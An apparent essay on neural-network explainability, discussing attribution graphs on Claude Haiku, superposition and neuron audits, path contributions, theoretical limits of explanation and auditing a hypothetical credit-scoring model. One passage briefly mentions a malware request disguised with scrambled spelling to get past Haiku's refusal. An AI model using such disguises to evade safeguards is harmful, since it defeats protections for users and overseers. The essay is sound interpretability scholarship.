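Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

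The last result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before running the tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But the graph contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the explanation "It worked out the state and then the capital" is true but leaves out a shortcut that operates at the same time.

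This example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures come from the frozen attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model picked that word out of all the earlier ones. In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

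Labels can be wrong even in simple arithmetic. For 36 + 59, the researchers found one group of features that handles the last digits and another that estimates the size of the sum. They admit that, working from example texts alone, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

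Interventions can mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure guarantees that the effect will agree with the graph for some pairs of features, so they rely most on changes in the model's answer. In more general tests, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off, but predictions of a change's effects many layers later were much less accurate.

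These gaps matter most to someone who wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues think that their method might reveal dangerous reasoning, but that finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model is harmless.

### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Much of this loss begins with the decision to replace the neurons. Researchers usually replace them because of a theory called superposition, which holds that a network needs more concepts than it has neurons and so represents each concept by a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons: 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form three pairs, and 1,000 neurons form 499,500. If the theory is right, neuron 1 has no meaning on its own, just as the bank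 told Lucie that the number 13,483 had none.

Researchers then have to find the right combinations, usually by training another network such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a short list of features. According to Astral Codex Ten, many researchers were disappointed with this approach by 2024 or 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

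On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have understandable meanings. He had helped popularize the opposite view by co-writing a 2020 paper about a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. The neuron became a standard example of one with unrelated functions. He now thinks it responds to a V shape, which the face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

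Cammarata's evidence about language models comes from two audits. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The second audit, which he calls preliminary, covers the newer model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

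A sample of 500 puts the first figure within about four percentage points, so the definition is a bigger worry than chance. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, with positive and negative activations counted separately, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. A "main job" may also come with smaller offshoots, as with one neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

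Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that labels for individual neurons will add up to a complete picture. To take a silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The small network for coloured blocks has the same problem, because someone who correctly labelled its inputs "blue" and "box" would still have to find out how it combines them.

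*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Cammarata. It found that explanations built from neurons need no more units than those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. This result concerns the length of an explanation, not whether anyone can understand its parts.

Other evidence counts against neurons. Ameisen and colleagues earlier found that transcoders did much better than neurons on their measures, although the comparison included only neurons whose activation was above a threshold. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the combinations of neurons that vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand.

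The best units may differ from one network to another. For large language models, neurons now look like a much better starting point than they did a few years ago. Because neurons belong to the original model, researchers who use them as a filter don't need an imperfect copy of the model, or error nodes to correct the copy's errors. They still have to label the neurons, prune the connections and deal with attention.

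### Paths that cancel out

Good labels for every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons interact. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by studying paths, each of which starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. SmartCredit has about 13 million connections but roughly 10²⁶ paths (100,000 × 128¹⁰). A 12-layer network that Liu and colleagues studied has about 10²⁸ paths.

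They measure how much each path contributes to the difference between the output for an input *x* and the output for a baseline *x′*. For a path that starts at input *i*, the contribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (slope of step 1) × (slope of step 2) × … × (slope of last step) dα.

Each slope measures how much a neuron's activation changes when the previous neuron's activation rises slightly. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to *x*. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the difference in output, and those of the paths from one pixel add up to that pixel's Integrated Gradients score.

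There are too many paths to list, about 10²⁸, but a program can find the strongest ones. It builds paths one neuron at a time and calculates an upper limit on what any completion of each partial path could contribute. It always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a finished path contributes more than every remaining limit, it must be the strongest one left. In tests, the running time grew in proportion to the number of paths requested, and a laptop could handle the 12-layer network.

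Liu and colleagues found a neuron in a handwritten-digit recognition network that was very active for pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score included strong positive and strong negative ones, which nearly cancelled out. A filter that ranks neurons by their net effect would discard this neuron, even though a lot of the computation runs through it.

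Negative contributions are often essential to what a network detects. A car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the same parts in the opposite positions inhibit it. An explanation that mentioned only windows and wheels would wrongly imply that an upside-down car activates the detector just as strongly. Cancellation also makes interventions harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite research in which disabling one part of a language model led other parts to compensate, so the disabled part seemed to matter much less than it did.

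The new method still needs a filter. The total is exact for all the paths together, but the strongest million are only about one in 10²² of them. That million might account for most of the output or very little of it. People also have to find out what the neurons along each path mean.

### Explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic interpretability can show how a system's parts work together, which other explanation methods can't. People need to know this to predict what the system will do with new inputs, because nobody can test it on every possible input. LIME and counterfactual explanations each answer a narrow question, and Kästner and Crook don't think any collection of such answers reveals the system's organisation. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into parts, finding out what each part does, and checking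 the result with experiments.

They call the resulting explanation "holistic", a stricter term than "global". A chart of how income affects credit scores on average is global, but it doesn't show how SmartCredit works.

Their main example of the benefit is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heatmap could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so they could expect other labels to cause similar errors. This is an advantage over a heatmap, although anyone who had seen the error could have guessed the same and tried a few more labels.

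The claim that the approach already explains whole systems is less convincing. The curve circuit is one part of the early layers of one network, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim to find connections that hold for every input, and that their own graphs do not achieve this. They looked for such connections in Haiku and had some success with addition, but found most of the others difficult to understand. Kästner and Crook therefore give good reason to think that a holistic explanation would need this kind of research, but much less reason to expect the research to produce one.

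They discuss six objections themselves. The most obvious is that large models are too complicated, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. They reply that researchers can look for patterns that repeat, as the curve detectors do at different angles, and that software can do some of the searching. They add that a useful explanation needn't go down to individual parameters. This approach works well for curves, but Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is massive complexity, even behind simple answers.

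A related objection is that networks may not divide into parts with separate jobs. Kästner and Crook answer that this is a matter of degree and that the only way to find out is to try. They give a similar answer to the worry that we lack the concepts to describe what a network does, noting that scientists regularly invent new ones.

Another objection, that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of work, has a strong reply. Researchers can read every weight in a network, repeat any experiment exactly, and change one neuron without disturbing the others, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

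Speed is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand the graph for a single prompt, and longer to check it. Companies release new models faster than anyone can study the old ones. Kästner and Crook hope findings will transfer between similar models. They add that a slow process could be good because it would give governments time to react, but that helps only if the law makes companies wait for the results.

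The last objection is that even a complete account of a network wouldn't let us predict what will happen when people use it. Someone could know every circuit in SmartCredit and not know how bank staff will treat an applicant with a score of 550. Kästner and Crook accept this, and also that the research may be worth its cost only when the stakes are high. The stakes may be high enough in mortgage lending, but replacing SmartCredit with a short formula would probably be cheaper for Lucie's bank than reverse engineering it.

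## Whether the filtering problem can be solved in principle

Nobody knows how to replace a large language model with a short formula. Some researchers argue that nobody will ever fully explain such models, while others think that the explanations are already inside them. They often have different ideas of success in mind. A filter could work:

- for every possible classifier, including those that nobody would build
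- for the classifiers that training produces
- for one stated purpose, such as checking whether a bank used a forbidden feature
- for every audience, from the bank's engineers to its applicants

A proof that no filter works for every possible classifier leaves open whether one works for SmartCredit.

### Counting the possible classifiers

Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He is thinking mainly of superintelligent systems that act in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses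 is explainable.

He illustrates unexplainability with a network that approves mortgages on the basis of 100 facts about each applicant. If the bank reports all 100 facts and all the weights, it has merely copied out the model. If it reports only the one or two most important facts, it ignores the rest, and the decision might have been different without them.

His general argument treats explaining as lossless compression, like making a zip file from which a computer can later recover every letter of the original. No such method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

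The same counting works for classifiers. Five yes/no features can combine in 32 ways, and a classifier answers yes or no to each combination, so there are 2³² possible classifiers, about 4.3 billion. Fewer than 2²⁰ descriptions, about a million, are shorter than 20 bits. Even if each one describes a different classifier, under 0.03% of the classifiers have such a description. Using a different description language can change which classifiers have short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit. With ten features, it takes 1,024 bits to write out all of a classifier's answers, and at most one classifier in about 17 million has a description shorter than 1,000 bits.

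So no filter can produce a short, exact and complete description of every possible classifier. Explaining single decisions doesn't get around this if the explanation has to be a sufficient set. Suppose a bank has 100 yes/no facts about each applicant and tossed a coin in advance to set the result for each possible combination. An explanation that leaves out four facts covers 16 combinations, and the chance that the other 15 all have the applicant's result is 1 in 2¹⁵. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose the four facts, so some choice almost certainly works. If the explanation leaves out five facts, the chance drops to 1 in 2³¹, and there are only about 75 million ways to choose them, so probably none works. The shortest explanation of a typical decision would list 96 of the 100 facts.

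Even this absurd bank can easily answer some narrow questions. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed her result, the bank can look it up and answer truthfully.

### What training makes likely

Lucie's bank didn't pick SmartCredit at random from all possible classifiers. The counting argument would apply to SmartCredit only if training tended to produce functions that can't be compressed, and experiments with small networks suggest it doesn't.

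Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes/no inputs, which allow 128 input combinations and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Simple functions, meaning those whose 128 answers compress well, came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. They estimate that even in a version with a weaker bias toward simplicity, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

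They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better on the test than guessing. The networks did much better, as long as the rule they had to learn was simple.

This answers the counting argument well for trained models, but it doesn't show that their functions are simple enough to explain. In the standard network, the bias towards simple functions and the greater number of complex ones roughly cancelled out, so complex functions were about as likely overall as simple ones. A network that does a complicated task well will also be complicated.

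Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a theorem that also covers trained models. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation is itself a function meant to imitate the model, and its complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, then it must disagree with the model on at least one input. If it agreed everywhere, its program would also compute the model, and the model would be less complex than assumed.

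A single disagreement among 10³⁰ possible loan files would satisfy the theorem but would not matter in practice. The theorem also defines a model's complexity by the length of its shortest program, not by its number of weights. If a network with 150,000 connections had learned a three-line rule, those three lines would explain it perfectly.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take the difficulty of the task into account. They prove that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. If we leave out some small terms, their inequality is

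−log Q(y | x) + L ≥ C(y | x).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer *y* for the input *x*, L is the length of an explanation of what the model does with *x*, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes *y* from *x*. Someone with the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and then identify *y* from a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together can't be shorter than C(y | x), because they form a program that computes *y* from *x*.

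For a model that writes essays or draws pictures, C(y | x) may be thousands of bits, so the limit rules out short explanations. It rules out almost nothing for a classifier, because a score between 1 and 1000 takes only ten bits to write down, whatever is in the applicant's file. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "550" would be a completely faithful explanation of what SmartCredit does with Lucie's file, because anyone who has it can compute the output. They point out that the argument also applies to a network's internal states if we count those as part of the output, but a completely faithful explanation would then have to reproduce the trace of those states, which no filter is meant to do. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for a particular use.

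### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy's claim about incomprehensibility depends on the audience. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications may be too long or too intricate for anyone to follow. He compares the gap between superintelligent systems and adults to the gap between adults and a five-year-old, who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg. He predicts that people will fail to understand any idea that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.

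The IQ figure shouldn't count for much, because IQ ranks people by their performance on tests and doesn't measure how complicated an idea they can follow with colleagues, notes and ten years to work on it. The example of the seed and the egg weakens his argument, because the child learns something true that is detailed enough for her purpose.

No explanation works for every audience, since a toddler can't follow even the three-line rule for re-arrest. Yampolskiy's argument needs the much stronger claim that there are some explanations nobody could understand. That may well be true of a superintelligent system, but his evidence is mostly analogies, and he claims it only for *some* decisions. A filter could still work for nearly all the decisions that banks and hospitals make.

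He also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms. He argues that if decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. But the complete trace proves that SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and every classifier that finishes its calculation produces a similar proof. Gödel's theorem could matter only if the bank had to prove that its decision was right, which is different from explaining how the classifier reached it.

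### Computational irreducibility

A physicist can find where a simple pendulum will be after 1,000 swings by putting the time into a formula instead of working through every swing. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex systems have no such shortcut, so nobody can predict them in far fewer steps than they take themselves. He calls this computational irreducibility. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) distinguishes it from classes like P and NP, which concern how the work grows across many inputs, whereas a single run from a single starting point can be irreducible.

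In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that machine learning, like biological evolution, keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand it. If developers insisted on understandable solutions, he argues, they would lose access to irreducible processes and probably most of machine learning's successes. People can trace every step of a network, but he expects they will often find only that it "happens to work".

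In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball infers a trade-off between a network's power and how well people can interpret it. He expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, but warns that laws requiring perfect explainability will age badly. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and claims that the valuable part of a language model is exactly the part nobody can explain, though it grants that local and approximate explanations are useful for science and safety.

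Irreducibility is mainly an obstacle to prediction, and the bank can easily predict SmartCredit's output because a computer can do the 13 million multiplications in a moment. Lucie lacks a summary of the calculation. Even if a calculation has no shortcut to the full result, there may be a shortcut to the part that somebody cares about. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes hours, but anyone can tell whether the product is even by looking at the last digit of each.

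Researchers also haven't shown that trained networks are irreducible in general, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 evidently had a good short description. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) says that the concept lacks a robust formal definition, so it isn't clear what researchers would have to show. The paper also cites work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how people represent the problem. If so, a new vocabulary might make it possible to explain a network that seemed irreducible, as the word "odd" did for a classifier that had no short sufficient sets.

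The argument may apply better to how a network was trained than to how it makes decisions. Stein and Raidl compare training to placing a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny difference in position determines which side it rolls down. Small changes in the starting weights can lead to a very different network. They argue that developers couldn't remove this sensitivity without fundamentally changing how networks learn, so training may always be partly opaque. The bank might then never know why SmartCredit ended up with these weights, but it could still find out how they process Lucie's income.

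### Content that people have no words for

Even if a filter picked out exactly the right part of a network, people might still be unable to say what that part represents. Cappelen and Dever call such content "alien". Translation requires the system and its interpreters to have the same content, so it fails if the system's categories match none of ours.

In one thought experiment, a system draws maps and may redesign its own methods. It starts to use strange geometries and to mix distance with time and politics, until people can't recognise its output as maps. Output in English may also have unfamiliar content. A system might print "Lucie is high risk" without the words having their usual meaning.

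Cappelen and Dever think people could still find ways to communicate with such a system. Saying "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, while "I am in pain" is a report. The two aren't translations of each other, but a person who used only reports could get by quite well by treating every "ouch" as "I am in pain". People might similarly match a system's categories to the nearest human ones.

They could also adopt the category and name it, but the name would need to have the same content as the system's category. Cappelen and Dever's example is the invented word "gloobish". If it simply means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", people can use it without learning anything. Using such a word to explain a bank's refusal would be no more informative than saying that SmartCredit refused. To find a word with the right content, people have to know what gives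 the system's states their content, a question that Cappelen and Dever say they have only begun to address.

The argument is meant to show that alien content is possible, not that SmartCredit has any. If SmartCredit did, a regulator could still learn something about that content. Suppose researchers find an internal feature that strongly affects credit scores but that nobody can describe. The regulator can check whether the feature is usually active for applicants of one ethnic group and inactive for others, and can have the bank switch it off to see which scores change. That would be enough to investigate discrimination, although Lucie still wouldn't understand her score.

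### Explanations already in the network

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the hopeful view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities from its training data.
2. A regularity makes it possible to describe many cases briefly.
3. The network's internal steps use these regularities to produce its answers.
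4. So the steps are an implicit explanation of the answers, which researchers can extract instead of inventing one.

If this is right, an explanation has something definite to be faithful to. Consider the two-neuron network for coloured blocks, where *c* is 1 for blue and *s* is 1 for a box. "The output is 1 when c + s is even" gives the right answer for every block. But instead of computing whether a sum is even, the network uses one neuron for blue boxes and another for red cylinders. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, only an explanation that matches those intermediate steps is fully faithful.

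People may not be able to understand the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file is easier to understand than the original, although it is shorter. They therefore need a further assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. In its weak form, people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. They give no argument that either form is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability will run into insurmountable obstacles if the weak form is false.

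The principle assumes that few of the important concepts in a network are permanently alien to people. It also assumes that humans and the network belong to the same "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They have in mind something like the universality of computers, any one of which can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. But Lucie could simulate SmartCredit by working through its calculations by hand and still not understand it.

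A single important concept that no human could ever learn would refute the strong form, but in practice researchers could only show that nobody had learned it yet. The weak form is even harder to refute, because researchers first have to decide how to measure "most". As long as the complexity class is undefined, a defender can also dismiss any counterexample by putting the network in a higher class.

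A rougher test would measure how much of a network's behaviour people can predict with the best available explanations. If that share kept falling as networks grew, despite years of work, the weak form would look false. The mixed results of Anthropic's attribution graphs fit either outcome.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't imply that one filter would work for everyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no general algorithm could find the best explanation for all models and all purposes, because the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do.

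### Teaching people new concepts

One could test the optimistic view by looking for a concept that a machine has and humans lack, then trying to teach it to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes such an attempt with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. The researchers compared its games with human games and found features that the human games lacked. They then searched the network's activations for concepts and kept those that were absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI agent. For each concept, they gave four of the world's top grandmasters example positions to study.

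All four players did better afterwards than at the start. This is evidence against the idea that whatever a superhuman system knows must be beyond human understanding. The players learned from examples, as Cappelen and Dever suggested people might, and nobody had to translate the concepts into existing chess terms first.

However, the study tested only four people and compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also selected concepts that were likely to be teachable. They considered only those that correspond to a single direction in the network's activations, and dropped any that the other AI agent couldn't learn. So the result shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, but not what share of them. A player can also choose better moves without being able to state the new concept.

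The grandmasters were an unusually good audience because they had years of training in the subject. A loan officer might learn a new category of borrower from a few dozen files, but Lucie can't take a course before she appeals. Ayonrinde has since proposed ways to teach people machine concepts, in a 2025 paper that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites.

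### Proof and understanding

In *Complexity and Explainable AI*, Lance Fortnow (2023) recalls arguing with fellow computer scientist Ryan Williams about what would happen if P equalled NP and someone found a fast, practical method for NP-complete problems. Fortnow pointed out that such a method would find the smallest possible circuit for a task like the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People would then have a perfect circuit but no idea why it worked, so he thought that P = NP would make matters worse.

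Williams replied that the same method would also find the shortest proof that the circuit did what they wanted, or of any other true claim about it that interested them. The proof might be incomprehensible, but software could check it. Fortnow concluded that people might not understand how the circuit worked, but could answer any question about it.

They both seem to be right, but about different things. Williams's method would remove the computational obstacles to filtering. A bank could quickly find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, and could prove that nothing else was needed. That proof would assure an applicant about the omitted facts, which a single experiment can't do. But the smallest set could still be too large to be useful, as it is for the odd-number classifier, and the method would prove only claims that somebody had thought to make.

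A small circuit can be hard to follow, because engineers who want to save parts often make one part do several jobs.

In 2023 Fortnow concluded that people who want explanations should look for stronger algorithms, since those can explain themselves. Google Translate had used male pronouns for the mathematician Vera Sós in an obituary translated from Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns. ChatGPT corrected them, and when Fortnow asked why, it answered that Vera is a woman's name. A reader asked how he knew this was an explanation and not more "parroting". Fortnow admitted that his reasoning was somewhat circular and said the best one could hope for was an overly simplified view.

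ChatGPT gave a good reason for using female pronouns, but the name may not have caused it to use them. Fortnow could have tested this by changing "Vera" to a man's name and asking for the translation again.

### Fixing the question in advance

Many of these difficulties disappear if someone first states exactly what they want to know. For example, the bank may be able to answer the seemingly modest question "Did feature X matter?" by running SmartCredit once more. No theorem about compression rules this out, and it can work however alien the network's concepts are.

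But "matter" has several meanings. Suppose that a bank approves anyone who has a job or savings, and an applicant has both. Her job was enough to get her approved, but she would have been approved without it, so whether it mattered depends on which meaning is used.

- If she wants to know whether losing the job alone would have changed the result, the answer is no.
- If she wants to know whether the job appears in any minimal sufficient set, the answer is yes, because it is sufficient by itself.
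- If she wants its Shapley value, and a coin toss decides each missing fact, the answer is 1/8.

All three answers are exactly true of the classifier. Someone has to choose between them, and a bank that chooses after seeing the answers can pick the one that suits it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about whole networks. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

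Fixing the question therefore moves part of the filtering problem from the explanation to the choice of question. This is still progress, because it changes who makes the choice and when. If a legislature requires banks to report whether changing an applicant's sex alone would have changed the decision, the public can debate the rule before anyone applies for a loan and an auditor can check every answer, neither of which is possible when the filter is hidden in the bank's software.

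The bank could also try to test every combination of input changes. SmartCredit has about 100,000 inputs. If the bank tries only one new value for each, changing the inputs one at a time takes about 100,000 runs, which is easy, but changing every pair takes about 5 billion runs and every group of three about 167 trillion. The bank would then need a filter for the results.

Fixed questions work best for known dangers, such as discrimination by sex or race. Nobody would have thought to ask whether the horse classifier relied on a watermark.
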